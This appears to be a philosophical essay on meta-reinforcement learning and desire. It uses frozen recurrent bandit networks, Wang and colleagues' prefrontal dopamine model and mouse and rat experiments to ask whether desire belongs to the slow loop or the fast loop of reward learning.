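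Human cases suggest that the reset may not matter much for desire. Suppose a patient who cannot form lasting memories learns over an hour that the left of two drawers contains biscuits, then forgets by the next day. Few people would conclude that the patient never wanted biscuits, or learned nothing during that hour. The patient has lost the knowledge of how to get them. The patient's desire to open the left drawer was only instrumental, and the network's leaning towards the left lever resembles it. If the network has an intrinsic desire for payouts, the reset does not erase it.

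### Learning or inference about the task

The comparison with the patient raises a different objection. Finding out which drawer contains biscuits is a change in belief, and perhaps the network too is only working out which task it is in. Duan and colleagues write that the agent must act differently "according to its belief over which" problem it currently faces.

Ortega and colleagues explain why training would produce something like this. The computer picks a task, call it k, but the network sees only what happens. Suppose many training episodes have produced the same history so far. Some of them come from one task and some from another, and the more likely a task was to produce this history, the more often it will be the source. Averaged over those episodes, the probability of the next observation is

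P(next | past) = Σ_k P(k | past) × P(next | k, past)

Someone could make this prediction by using Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in light of evidence, to work out how likely each task is. The predictions that are best on average therefore match the Bayesian ones, and training pushes the network towards them without anyone programming the rule. Ortega and colleagues call the result amortised, meaning that training has done the inference in advance. An agent that chooses levers also has to find a good policy, so training must improve its actions as well as its predictions.

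Researchers trained a network of 20 LSTM units on coin tosses and plotted its memory states. The plot closely resembled a diagram of an ideal predictor that counts heads and tails. In the ideal predictor, a head followed by a tail leads to the same state as a tail followed by a head, because the order does not affect the estimate.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the idea on fourteen tasks with known best solutions, four of them two-armed bandits. The networks behaved virtually the same as the best solutions. To compare the internal workings, the researchers trained a separate network to translate the states of one system into the states of the other, then checked whether the translated states gave the right outputs. Translating a trained network's states into those of the Bayesian solution worked well, but the reverse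 was less accurate. The researchers suspect that the trained networks store more than they need, such as the order of tosses when only the totals matter.

A resemblance between states is weak evidence on its own. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated fairly well, probably because a large random network gives each history its own state. The tasks were also simple enough to solve exactly, and Mikulik and colleagues say that cases where training stops short of the best policy need more study. Duan and colleagues' network on 50 levers was probably one of those cases.

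If the account is broadly right, an objector can say that the frozen network does not learn from reward. Its weights already contain a response to every record it might meet, and the payouts only determine which response it uses. Similarly, a traveller who runs both taps in a strange hotel finds out which is hot, but the warm water does not train her in anything.

The objector can add that the bandit results are unsurprising. When some facts about the environment are hidden, any good policy must depend on what has happened so far, and the last reward is just one more observation. Some of the behaviour might even come from a crude rule that needs very little memory, such as staying with the lever that most recently gave a reward. Such a rule does not explain why the network gave up reward to pull the informative lever, or why its learning rate changed with the situation. Still, a policy's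 dependence on past rewards is not enough to show that the network is doing something beyond inference.

The best reply, I think, is that inference and reward learning are not always different things. In the hand example, the change in a lever's estimate m after n pulls and a new reward r can be written as

new m = m + (r − m) / (n + 3)

The left lever's first win gives 1/2 + (1 − 1/2)/3 = 2/3, as in the table, and the failure that follows gives 2/3 + (0 − 2/3)/4 = 1/2. This is an update by prediction error, with a learning rate that shrinks as evidence accumulates, and here it is equivalent to the Bayesian calculation. Showing that the network approximates Bayesian inference therefore does not show whether it computes prediction errors, since a system that kept only counts would behave in the same way. A reward theorist who thinks desire requires a distinct learning signal would have to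 look for one inside the network.

Following a fixed rule does not stop the network from learning. An ordinary program that keeps its values in a table also follows a fixed rule and changes only the entries, yet nobody denies that it learns. Ortega and colleagues likewise describe the product of training as an update rule and "an entire reasoning procedure", and Mikulik and colleagues say that the same system can be seen as an adaptive policy or as an online learning algorithm. The outer loop can in principle produce a much wider range of behaviour, while the inner loop works well only on tasks similar to those in its training. For example, networks had trouble when they moved from correlated to independent levers. But this is a difference in scope, and it would be odd if a narrow scope disqualified something as learning.

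The objection is stronger when one considers that the payout matters to the update because of the information it carries. If an experimenter told the ideal chooser that the left lever would have paid on the last pull, the chooser would revise its estimate exactly as if it had received the money. The eleven-lever experiment comes close to this. A payout of 0.2 from the eleventh lever showed which lever to pull next, and a larger payout from it would not have been a reason to pull it again.

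Payouts must therefore be special because the network uses its information to get more of them. Suppose the outer loop had rewarded the network for avoiding payouts, while the network still observed every payout. The resulting network would probably keep a similar record of each lever but pull the worse one. Its apparent goal would be the opposite, and that difference would be in the weights.

### The mixed answer

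These considerations suggest that both loops contribute to desire. The outer loop creates a lasting disposition to treat payouts as reward. The weights store this disposition, so it survives a reset, as a standing desire should. The disposition takes effect in the inner loop, when a payout changes the network's activity and choices. No source cited here draws this conclusion about the bandit network, but it follows fairly naturally from the reward theory if learning through changes in activity alone counts as reward learning.

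Research on other training methods supports the claim that the outer loop sets how the inner loop responds to reward. Standard training produces agents that optimise only for average return, so they treat a certain payout of 0.5 and a 50% chance of 1 as equivalent. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that modified training made agents sensitive to risk and to ambiguity, so that they acted differently when they detected that they lacked knowledge. The same record of rewards could lead to different choices, depending on how the outer loop had shaped the weights.

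The outer loop made the disposition, but I think it would be misleading to say that each loop therefore carries half of the desire, because making a desire is different from having one. Evolution and upbringing presumably shaped the reward system that makes Juan respond to his partner's smile, but no one thinks that evolution wants the smile. On the mixed answer, the network still desires payouts once the weights are frozen, when the outer loop has no further part to play. That answer is therefore closer than its name suggests to the view that the inner loop carries desire, provided that the inner loop includes the weights that run it. The two loops also do not occupy separate parts of the system. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that one can separate the inner and outer stages in theory, although the design consists of a single recurrent network.

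Someone who accepts the inference objection would resist this. If nothing that happens in a frozen network is reward learning, then on the reward theory the network has no desires once training stops, and only the outer loop could have given it any. But weights update only after a batch of tasks, so two copies of the network in the middle of the same task can have the same weights and activity even though one is frozen and the other is due for an update. Both will make the same choices for the rest of the task, yet the outer-loop view has the awkward implication that only the copy due for an update wants payouts.

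A reward theorist could accept this, because the theory never tied desire to behaviour. One copy is connected to a program that will learn from its payouts and the other is not, much as one person might have a working reward system and another a disconnected one. But then the desire belongs to the network and the training program together, not to the network that pulls the levers. The mixed answer may also have to allow for this combined system during training, since the training program uses the same payouts to change the weights. There would then be two candidates for having the desire until the weights are frozen, and one afterwards.

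Pober's version of the theory, which ties desire to expected reward, divides desire differently between the weights and the hidden state. The weights of a trained bandit network plausibly contain a general prediction that levers give a reward about half the time. The prediction that a particular lever gives rewards often forms during the episode and exists only in the hidden state. Since Pober thinks a desire needs an existing link between a cue and an outcome, part of what he would count as the network's standing desire would have to form again in every episode. The mixed answer places everything lasting in the weights, so it fits the original theory better than Pober's.

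The action-based theory would place the frozen network's desire in the weights too, assuming the network has something like beliefs, because the weights make it pull whichever lever its record favours. Most of this dispute doesn't matter on that theory, since it would make no difference whether the record changes by learning or by inference.

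## The prefrontal cortex model in which dopamine trains a second learner

The frozen bandit network is software, but Schroeder and Arpaly developed their reward theory for people and animals. In a 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues propose that the brain also contains a slow reward learner that trains a fast one. If they are right, we can ask which loop carries desire in people too, and Schroeder's claims about where the reward system is in the brain may help answer that question.

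### Three premises and a second algorithm

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release onto others. On the standard account, brief rises and falls in dopamine signal the reward prediction error. They change the strength of connections in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, so that actions that brought reward become more likely.

Wang and colleagues describe two findings that fit this account badly. The first is that neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also track recent choices and rewards and turn them into estimates of value. The brain therefore seems to have two reward learners, one that works by changing connections and one that works by changing activity. The second finding is that dopamine signals also reflect the structure of the task. Some researchers had suggested that the dopamine system simply ties rewards to actions, while the prefrontal cortex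 uses a model of the task.

The new theory starts from three premises:

- The prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with the parts of the basal ganglia (a group of structures that includes the striatum) and of the thalamus to which it connects. The network takes in perceptions and information about recent actions and rewards, and it produces actions and estimates of value.
- Dopamine carries a prediction error that adjusts the connections in this network, by a procedure that uses no model of the task.
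- The animal faces a series of related tasks, so it has to keep working out which situation it is in.

Earlier research supported each premise. The new claim is that when all three hold, a second learning algorithm appears in the network's activity. Dopamine shapes the connections over a long series of tasks, and the network's activity does most of the quick learning within each task.

To test this, Wang and colleagues used the same design as in the bandit experiments. In most of the simulations, a network of 48 LSTM units represented the prefrontal network, and an actor-critic algorithm represented learning by dopamine. The network supplied both value estimates in the prediction error. They ran six simulations of earlier experiments, always with the weights frozen during testing. They did not tune the model to fit the data and looked only for the same broad patterns, which is a fairly loose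 standard.

### Reward history and learning rates in prefrontal activity

The first simulation drew on two studies of monkeys, one by Tsutsui and colleagues and one by Lau and Glimcher. The monkeys chose between two targets by looking at one of them, and each target sometimes gave juice. In the simulated version, the probability that target a would pay was

p(a) = 1 − (1 − p₀(a))^(n(a)+1)

where p₀(a) is the target's basic payout rate and n(a) is the number of trials for which it has gone unchosen. If the basic rates are 0.4 and 0.1, the poorer target's chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, after four trials without a visit. An occasional look at it is then worthwhile, and a good strategy is to divide one's choices roughly in proportion to what each target yields. The monkeys did this.

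Tsutsui and colleagues also recorded from neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. Some encoded the last choice, some the last reward, and some the current value of the targets or the coming choice. Wang and colleagues trained their network for about 15,000 episodes and then tested it for 500. It divided its choices much as the monkeys had, even at payout rates left out of training, and its units encoded the same variables.

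This is relevant to the reward theory's requirement that representing an outcome should drive learning. Past rewards affected the network's choices while its weights were frozen, so only its activity could have carried that effect forward. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between a unit's activity and the last reward, because a unit could show that correlation without contributing to learning.

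The second simulation concerned how quickly a learner should revise its estimates. Behrens and colleagues had given people a two-armed bandit whose payout probabilities stayed fixed in some periods and switched often in others. If a lever's estimated value is 0.75 and a pull brings no reward, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 0.675, and a rate of 0.5 lowers it to 0.375. The lower rate works better when the probabilities are stable, because the learner doesn't overreact to bad luck, but a higher rate works better when they keep changing. People used higher learning rates in the volatile periods, and activity in the dorsal cingulate cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, followed estimates of how volatile the task was.

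After training the network on 40,000 episodes of varying volatility, Wang and colleagues froze its weights and fitted a standard learning rule to short stretches of its choices. The network's learning rate also rose in volatile periods, as the 2016 network's had in a similar test, and 37 ± 1% of its units tracked the volatility. In a supplementary test, they reduced the activity of the two units that tracked volatility most strongly, and the network then learned more slowly, so these units helped to set the learning rate.

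The algorithm that trained the network had a learning rate of 0.00005, and Wang and colleagues stress that the learning rates in the network's behaviour were orders of magnitude larger. The comparison is inexact, because the training rate scales changes to the weights, while the behavioural rate is the fraction of a surprise that goes into an estimate of value. A tiny change to many weights can also have a large effect on behaviour. The behavioural rate rose and fell while the weights were fixed, which is better evidence that the two algorithms differ.

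### Dopamine errors that reflect inference

The third simulation matters most for desire, because it concerns the dopamine signal itself. It models an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues in which a monkey had to look at a target that appeared on the left or right of a screen. One side gave juice and the other gave nothing, and now and then the sides swapped without warning.

Suppose looking at the left target has been earning juice, juice is worth 1, γ is 1, and the two targets are equally common, so the monkey expects 0.5 before either one appears. The reward then switches to the right target. The monkey looks at the left target and gets no juice, and on the next trial the right target appears. A learner that stores a separate value for each target still gives the right one a value of 0, because it has had no new experience with it. Its error when the target appears is 0 + 0 − 0.5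 = −0.5. A learner that knows one target is rewarded whenever the other is not gives the right target a value of 1, so its error is 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The monkeys' dopamine neurons followed the second pattern. Their response to the other target changed dramatically straight after the swap, before the monkeys had experienced its new value. The network's prediction errors changed in the same way. Wang and colleagues explain that the value estimates in these errors come from the prefrontal network, which had learned the task's structure during training. The network's activity pattern at the start of each trial showed which side was rewarded, and this pattern flipped after a swap.

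The match was imperfect, since the monkeys' dopamine response was smaller for inferred values than for experienced ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the difference but point out that in other animals doing the same task, the lateral habenula, a region that can suppress dopamine neurons, responded much more similarly in the two conditions.

The fourth simulation used the two-step task, which tests whether a learner uses a model of how its actions lead to outcomes. In the simulated version, each of two actions led to its usual state 80% of the time and to the other state 20% of the time. One state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities occasionally swapped. If the left action leads to the right action's usual state and a reward follows, a learner that only links actions with rewards will choose left again, but one that knows where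 each action usually leads will choose right.

Rats and people tend to behave like the model-based learner, and so did the frozen network, although the algorithm that trained it used no model. The network's prediction errors also matched those of an algorithm that planned ahead (r² = 0.89) and had almost nothing in common with the part of the errors unique to a model-free algorithm. In the original study by Daw and colleagues, people's brain signals showed a mixture of model-based and model-free errors, so the network was more purely model-based than people. According to the supplementary notes, the network might have produced these results without planning, by working out which state was currently giving reward and keeping a separate set of action values for each case.

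The fifth simulation was based on Harlow's experiments on learning to learn in monkeys. A monkey chose between the same two unfamiliar objects for six trials, with food always hidden under the same one, and then two new objects replaced them. Practised monkeys needed only one trial to learn which object to choose. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 256 LSTM units on a version of the task that used pairs of photographs on a simulated screen. Only 14 of the 50 trained networks learned from a single trial as the monkeys did, though these could do so even with photographs they had never seen. The theory's premises may be enough to make a second algorithm possible, but on this harder task they did not reliably produce a good one.

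### Dopamine as an input to the fast loop

In the first five simulations, the network received the last reward as a plain number. The brain has no obvious counterpart to this input, but Wang and colleagues say that any signal that reliably accompanies reward would serve, such as the taste of juice or dopamine. If the signal were dopamine, it would both adjust connections slowly and immediately signal to the prefrontal network how the last action turned out.

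The sixth simulation explored the second possibility. The model now had two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic received the last reward and estimated value. The actor chose the actions and, instead of the reward, received the prediction error computed from the critic's estimates.

This model reproduced an experiment by Stopper and colleagues, in which rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large one. Rats chose the risky lever less when the researchers blocked dopamine as the large reward arrived, and more when they triggered dopamine after that lever gave nothing. In the simulation, the safe option always gave a reward of 1. The risky option gave 4 with a probability of 0.125 in some episodes and 0.5 in others, so it was worth 0.5 or 2 on average. Wang and colleagues subtracted 4 from the reward prediction error whenever the risky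 option gave a reward, or added 1 whenever it didn't, and the model's choices shifted in the same directions as the rats'.

On the standard account, the rats changed their behaviour because dopamine had altered their connections. The model's weights were frozen, so the false error signal could have worked only by changing the actor's activity. This shows that dopamine *could* influence choice by the fast route, but not that it did in the rats. In DeepMind's summary, Wang and colleagues go further and say the frozen-weight results show that dopamine-like reward "isn't only used to adjust weights". The simulations show this for the networks, but for brains it is still a hypothesis that needs animal experiments.

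### Does the model explain anything about the cortex?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a LessWrong post about the 2018 theory. He argued that the result should surprise nobody because a good policy for a bandit problem has to depend on past rewards, which he called "extremely basic RL theory". He did not deny that one could describe the result as a separate learning algorithm, and he agreed that the learning takes place in the activations. He objected to people treating an expected result as important evidence.

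*Meta-learned models of cognition*, which Botvinick and Wang wrote with others, presents much the same fact as an advantage. It proposes a psychology research programme that builds on work by Ortega, Mikulik and others on meta-learning and Bayesian inference.

Shah's objection limits what the simulations can show about brains. If almost any well-trained recurrent network would behave like the monkeys, the match shows mainly that the monkeys behaved sensibly, and they could have acquired that ability in other ways. Some of it may have evolved, and animals also learn the structure of their surroundings without reward, according to the paper's own supplementary notes. But the predictability of the result also helps the theory in one way, because if the three premises are true of the brain, something like the second algorithm should appear there. The dispute is then about whether the premises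 are true, above all whether dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in the way the theory requires.

Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI, disputes this premise for part of the cortex. In *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies*, he strongly agrees that dopamine carries a reward prediction error that drives reinforcement learning. But he thinks that in parts of the amygdala and some inner (medial) areas of the prefrontal cortex, dopamine instead acts as the teaching signal in supervised learning. After a blow to the head, for example, a circuit that controls flinching might receive a signal that it should have flinched a moment earlier. This signal applies to one particular response, whereas a reward prediction error evaluates whatever the animal has just done.

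Each account could be true of a different area. Wang and colleagues modelled the whole prefrontal cortex as one network, and say a fuller theory must address the differences between its regions. Most of their data come from the circuit that links the upper (dorsal) prefrontal cortex with the basal ganglia. The cingulate area in the volatility study lies on the inner surface of the brain, though, so the two accounts may compete there.

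Byrnes also doubts that "meta" adds much. Someone who discovers that flashcards help with studying has learned how to learn, and they have also learned that a certain kind of action helps in the long run. Byrnes suspects people learn this with the same part of the cortex, and in the same way, as they learn to flatter powerful people. If so, the brain has one reward learner with some very abstract habits, and there may be no second learner for desires to belong to. But this objection is about what dopamine teaches the cortex. Once the cortex has learned its habits, its activity still has to register each new reward and adjust the next choice, and the theory calls this activity the second algorithm.

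### The natural-kind argument for the outer loop

Schroeder and Arpaly identify desires with states of the brain's reward system. Pober reports that Schroeder (2004) located that system in a circuit made up of the ventral tegmental area, the substantia nigra and the basal ganglia. The first two are small midbrain regions that contain most of the brain's dopamine neurons.

In the 2018 model, dopamine trains the network's connections, which is the slow outer loop's job. A follower of Schroeder could therefore argue that desires belong to the slow loop, because desires are states of the reward system, the reward system is the dopamine circuit, and that circuit runs the slow loop. Neither Schroeder nor Wang and colleagues make this argument, but it has some appeal. It would mean that a monkey's desire for juice lies in its dopamine system, and that its prefrontal cortex contributes only great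 skill at finding the juice.

The weak step is the claim that the dopamine circuit runs only the slow loop. Wang and colleagues include parts of the basal ganglia, including parts of the striatum, in the prefrontal network, so some of Schroeder's reward system lies inside the structure whose activity does the fast learning. If dopamine also carries information about recent rewards to the prefrontal network, as in the sixth simulation, then the ventral tegmental area and substantia nigra serve both loops as well. The argument would be stronger if the taste of juice carried this information instead, since the dopamine neurons would then drive only the slow changes. Where desire is located in the brain might therefore depend on which signal carries information about reward to the prefrontal cortex, and the simulations leave that open.

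The natural-kind method also causes trouble for the argument. The method is to look for whatever motivates action, and on the 2018 theory the network's activity produces the monkey's choices from one trial to the next. If two distinct reward learners share the role of desire, the word may, like "jade", fail to name a single kind. A reward theorist could avoid this by saying that one reward system has a signal with both slow and fast effects. That would keep desire where Schroeder put it, but would no longer favour the outer loop.

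Anatomy may be a poor guide here. If Byrnes is right, some dopamine signals teach an animal when to flinch, and it would be strange to conclude that the animal wants whatever produces those signals. Pober notes that other researchers dispute whether Schroeder's circuit computes reward, so he does not say where in the brain his own version of the reward system lies.

### Received and expected reward in the two loops

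The prediction error suggests another way to assign desires to loops. Arpaly and Schroeder associate desire with received reward, and Pober associates it with expected reward. In the 2018 model, the prefrontal network's activity produces the value estimates V, which represent expected reward. One might infer that Arpaly and Schroeder's theory places desire in the outer loop and Pober's version places it in the inner loop.

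The inference fails because both quantities appear in both loops.

| | Slow loop (changes connections) | Fast loop (changes activity) |
|---|---|---|
| Received reward, r | Part of the error that adjusts connections | Reaches the network as an input, by itself or as part of the error |
| Expected reward, V | Part of the same error; the trained connections also set what the network expects before it has any evidence | Changes with the network's activity, as when the paying side swaps |

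Whether received or expected reward matters for desire is a question about the terms of the reward prediction error. Answering it does not settle which loop carries desire, or the reverse, because the choice between loops is about what the error changes.

On the original theory, a desire for juice depends on whatever makes juice count as a reward. In the model, that is a rule, written by the experimenter, that gives juice a value of r = 1, and neither loop contains it. A brain must have some circuit that does the same job, and its output would feed the slow loop and perhaps the fast one too. On this reading, the monkey's desire for juice lies upstream of both loops, in the link between representing juice and the reward signal, which is close to Schroeder's own account of a standing desire.

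Pober's theory gives the fast loop a larger part, though smaller than it first seems. When the rewarded side switches, the network's activity alone turns the right-hand target from a sign of no juice into a sign of juice. The switch changes which target is the cue, but on Pober's account the monkey wants juice before and after it, because its reward system remains ready to respond to such cues. The trained connections hold the lasting readiness to treat either target as a cue for juice, depending on the evidence. The fast loop holds the momentary expectation that the juice is now on the right, which is closer to what Pober would call an occurrent desire.

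The sixth simulation also partly resolves a difficulty for Pober's theory, that V need not affect the choices of a single network. In the version with a separate actor and critic, the critic's expectation helps determine the error the actor receives, so a prediction of reward does influence later choices while every weight stays fixed.

The two theories would differ more, and so would the two loops, if the value of juice changed. Suppose a monkey's reward system stops responding to juice, so that r falls from 1 to 0. If the prefrontal network learns about rewards through dopamine, each sip produces a signal that the reward was lower than expected, and the network can stop choosing juice within the session. If it relies on the taste, it will keep treating that taste as rewarding until the slow loop has retrained its connections. During that time, if only the slow loop's learning counts, the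 original theory would imply that the monkey no longer wants juice. If the fast loop's learning counts as well, juice is still a reward for the part of the brain that chooses what to do.

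## Animal experiments that separate slow from fast reward learning

Wang and colleagues' theory assigns slow reward learning to changes in the connections between neurons and fast reward learning to the neurons' activity. If brains work this way, blocking changes in connections should stop an animal from getting better at a kind of task, but an animal that is already good at it should still follow rewards. A simulation can freeze every weight at once, but experimenters have to interfere with one brain region or chemical signal at a time. In most of the studies below, they do this by making certain neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then shining light into the brain through a thin fibre.

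### Blocking plasticity and silencing activity

*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, by Ryoma Hattori and colleagues, reports the most direct test. Mice licked one of two spouts for water. In a typical block of trials, one spout received a drop with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.1, and a drop stayed until the mouse collected it. The probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Within a session, a mouse had to track which spout had recently been giving more water, and mice got better at this over many sessions.

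The researchers used a light-activated inhibitor to stop neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes, from strengthening their connections. It blocks CaMKII, an enzyme needed for this strengthening, but leaves existing connections intact. Five mice received the light for three seconds after every choice throughout 30 sessions, and five control littermates lacked the inhibitor. The groups performed alike for the first five sessions. After that, the mice with the inhibitor chose the better spout less often and relied less on recent rewards, and they were still behind in the last ten sessions. The inhibitor delayed their learning but did not abolish it, perhaps because other regions could still change.

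Hattori and colleagues then trained five more mice to expert level before using the light, which they switched on in every other session. This time, blocking plasticity had no detectable effect on how well the mice followed the changing rewards.

Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex had the opposite result. In about 13% of trials, the researchers used light to shut it down on both sides during the wait before a choice. In six expert mice, over 43 sessions, the influence of past rewards largely disappeared on those trials. The mice instead followed a preference for one side, which drifted slowly over days and did not depend on recent rewards. The light had no such effect in five mice without the light-sensitive protein.

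This is what the theory predicts, but the fast learning could still depend on changing connections. The inhibitor blocks only one form of plasticity, and Hattori and colleagues say they cannot exclude others, such as brief changes in how much transmitter a neuron releases. It also acted in only one region, so connections elsewhere, for example in the striatum, could have been changing from trial to trial while the orbitofrontal cortex used the results. Five mice is also a small sample for concluding that an effect is absent.

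The influence of past rewards largely returned on the trials after a silenced one. Silencing therefore differs from resetting a recurrent network's hidden state, which would permanently erase its record of those rewards. Some of the mice's record must have survived outside the silenced activity, either in other regions or in connections between neurons. The orbitofrontal cortex may be needed to use the record without being the only place that holds it.

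Researchers also disagree about what this region does. In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) argue that it plays a different role in rats from the one the silenced mice suggest. Other work makes it hard to attribute fast learning to a single area. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, researchers silenced the medial prefrontal cortex of seven mice for 1.6 seconds after an outcome. Doing this on occasional trials had little effect on later choices, but doing it on every trial for half a session made the mice significantly slower to notice that the better side had changed.

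### Two tests from 2026

Le Moing, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Mice with impaired synaptic facilitation exhibit deficits in cognitive flexibility*, examined one of the possibilities that Hattori and colleagues had left open. At many synapses, recent activity briefly strengthens the next signal, an effect called facilitation. Mice that lack the gene Syt7 have much less facilitation. They learned unchanging reward rules about as well as normal mice, but they had trouble when the rules changed, and recent trials influenced their choices less. Differences in motivation or memory did not explain the result.

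If this holds up, fast learning in brains may depend partly on connections between neurons. That would count against a version of the theory in which the fast loop is only activity. It would be a weaker objection to the distinction between the loops, because facilitation is temporary and can hold a trace of recent events much as a hidden state does. Mice without the gene lack it throughout training, so the experiment cannot show whether the slow process, the fast one or both were impaired.

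The other test concerns how slow learning affects prefrontal activity. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, let four rats forage for sweetened milk in a maze with three patches, each with two reward ports. At first, each port gave milk with a stable probability. The researchers then changed the task so that a patch's ports rewarded a rat less the longer it stayed, and the patch recovered after the rat went elsewhere.

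Early on, the rats tended to stay in a patch until it ran out. After several days they made brief visits to a poorer patch and then returned to the best one, often even when the poorer patch had just paid. Sun and colleagues used the activity of prefrontal neurons to estimate how attractive it was to leave the current patch. On the first day with the new rule, a reward lowered this estimate. After five to seven days the estimate rose even after a reward, as it should if the rat knew that the patch was running down. In three of the four rats, the estimate also reset more strongly when the rat entered a recovered patch, before the rat had received any reward there.

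Slow learning changed how the rats' brains responded to each reward, as a meta-learning theory predicts. But the researchers recorded only neural activity and note that they did not probe synapses directly, so the results don't show that synaptic changes caused the new activity.

### Rewards that guide choice without dopamine

In the theory, dopamine trains the slow loop, but the theory does not specify whether dopamine also carries reward information to the fast loop. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, tested what dopamine contributes from one trial to the next.

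The experiment used a version of the two-step task with the same 80% and 20% odds as Wang and colleagues' simulation. A mouse poked its nose into a left or right port, which led to an upper or a lower port. In some blocks the upper port gave water with probability 0.8 and the lower with probability 0.2, in some these probabilities were reversed, and in others both ports gave water half the time. A sound signalled whether the trial was rewarded, just before any water came.

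When the mice won a reward at a port that their first choice rarely led to, they tended to switch to the other choice, as rats and people do. Their dopamine signals also reflected the task's structure. A reward at the upper port reduced the dopamine response to reaching the lower port on the next trial, so the mice seem to have inferred that the lower port was now worse.

Inference of this sort differs from reinforcement in how much each reward matters. In the task described in *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, only one of two sites can give a reward at any moment. A single reward shows that the current site is active, so ten rewards are no stronger evidence than one. A learner that only adds up rewards would value the site much more after ten rewards than after one.

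Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then used light to activate dopamine neurons in seven mice on a quarter of trials. Five control mice received the same light but lacked the light-sensitive protein. A burst just after the first choice made the mice slightly more likely to repeat that choice. A burst during the sound that announced the outcome had no significant effect on the next choice. The Bayes factor was 0.048, so the data were about 21 times more probable if the burst did nothing than if it acted like a reward. Suppressing dopamine neurons at the outcome in seven other mice also had no significant effect (Bayes factor 0.062, or about 16 to 1 in favor of no effect).

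The light was effective. In separate tests, the first group would poke a port to receive the stimulation, and suppressing dopamine made the second group avoid an action. Stimulation at the outcome also made mice start the next trial sooner, but it did not change which side they chose.

A network model suggests why a dopamine burst at the outcome does not affect the mouse's next choice between left and right. One part of the model, representing the prefrontal cortex, learned to predict the next observation. Another part, representing the basal ganglia, learned values and actions from prediction errors. With the weights held constant, the first part's activity tracked which port was currently giving rewards. A dopamine burst after a left poke strengthens poking left. But at the outcome, the mouse has just poked the upper port because it was lit, so a burst then strengthens poking the upper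 port when it is lit, not poking left or right.

This model keeps the two timescales of the 2018 theory, but its cortex learns by prediction, without a reward signal, and only its basal ganglia learn from dopamine. The experiment also counts against Wang and colleagues' suggestion that dopamine signals reward to the prefrontal cortex. If it did, an extra burst of dopamine at the outcome should have acted like a reward. In this task, the sound or the water seems to have provided that signal.

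*Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* found that models that update beliefs about a hidden state best explained both the choices and the dopamine release of mice in a two-armed bandit task. But in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, mice worked for dopamine stimulation itself. Turning a wheel one way produced a burst of stimulation 70% of the time and turning it the other way 10% of the time, until the two switched without warning. The mice adjusted their choices by trial and error, so dopamine can guide choice when it is the only reward. Here too a sound came before the burst, so the mice may have slowly learned from dopamine what the sound was worth and then used the sound as evidence about which way to turn.

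### Working memory and habit instead of reward learning

A different account explains fast reward learning by ordinary memory. Anne Collins and Michael Frank developed a task in which people learn by trial and error which of three keys goes with each of several pictures. People are nearly perfect after a few tries with two or three pictures, but improve gradually with six. Collins and Frank proposed that people use working memory, which is fast but holds little and only briefly, and that a slower reinforcement learning process takes over when there is too much to remember.

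Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets covering 594 people and concluded that the slow process did not behave like reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner should become less likely to press a key each time that key proves wrong. People did this when they had few pictures to learn. With six pictures, in most datasets, they were no better at avoiding old mistakes than new ones, and in two datasets they came to repeat old mistakes.

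The best-fitting model had a slow process that treated every response as correct. Suppose the link between a picture and a key has strength 0.3, the learning rate is 0.1, and the person presses that key and is wrong. A reinforcement learner lowers the link to 0.3 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.3) = 0.27. Collins's habit process raises it to 0.3 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.37 because the person pressed the key. This process learns nothing useful on its own, but working memory steers people towards right answers, and the habit process then strengthens whatever they do most. In simulations of a two-armed bandit, the combination looked much like reinforcement learning.

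Two other papers support this account. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, the model that best described people choosing among four options replaced the chosen option's old value with the latest reward, as working memory would. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports that stimulating dopamine release in one part of the striatum gradually biased mice towards one side over a session, which suggests that some dopamine teaches habits rather than values.

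Collins does not rule out a true reinforcement learner. A model that added one to the other two processes fitted worse but could also reproduce the pattern of errors, and other tasks might show such a learner more clearly. Dopamine may also support working memory. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* links dopamine to both processes and reports that people who produced more of it in part of the striatum were more accurate.

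Her findings threaten the meta-learning theory less than they seem to. The slow process in her model works over the minutes of one block, whereas the outer loop works over many tasks. A recurrent network that holds recent outcomes in its activity already has a kind of working memory, and meta-learning is one explanation of how it came to use those outcomes well. Her results do challenge the habit of treating any gradual improvement as evidence of learning from reward.

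### The argument from blocked plasticity

These results create a difficulty for anyone who explains desire by reward learning, though none of the researchers was studying desire. Hattori and colleagues' expert mice kept following rewards while plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex was blocked. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' mice followed rewards regardless of how the dopamine signal at the outcome changed. So either wanting water is something other than following rewards in this way, or it does not depend on that plasticity or that signal from moment to moment.

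Defenders of the action-based theory can take the first option with little difficulty. The mice still do what would get them water if their beliefs were true, and the theory doesn't depend on which mechanism updates those beliefs. Someone who places desire in the inner loop, and counts changes in activity as reward learning, also takes the first option, but with more difficulty. Part of the reward theory's appeal was that it tied desire to an identifiable system in the brain, and in the two-step task a reward changed the next choice by giving the mice information about the ports, regardless of what dopamine did.

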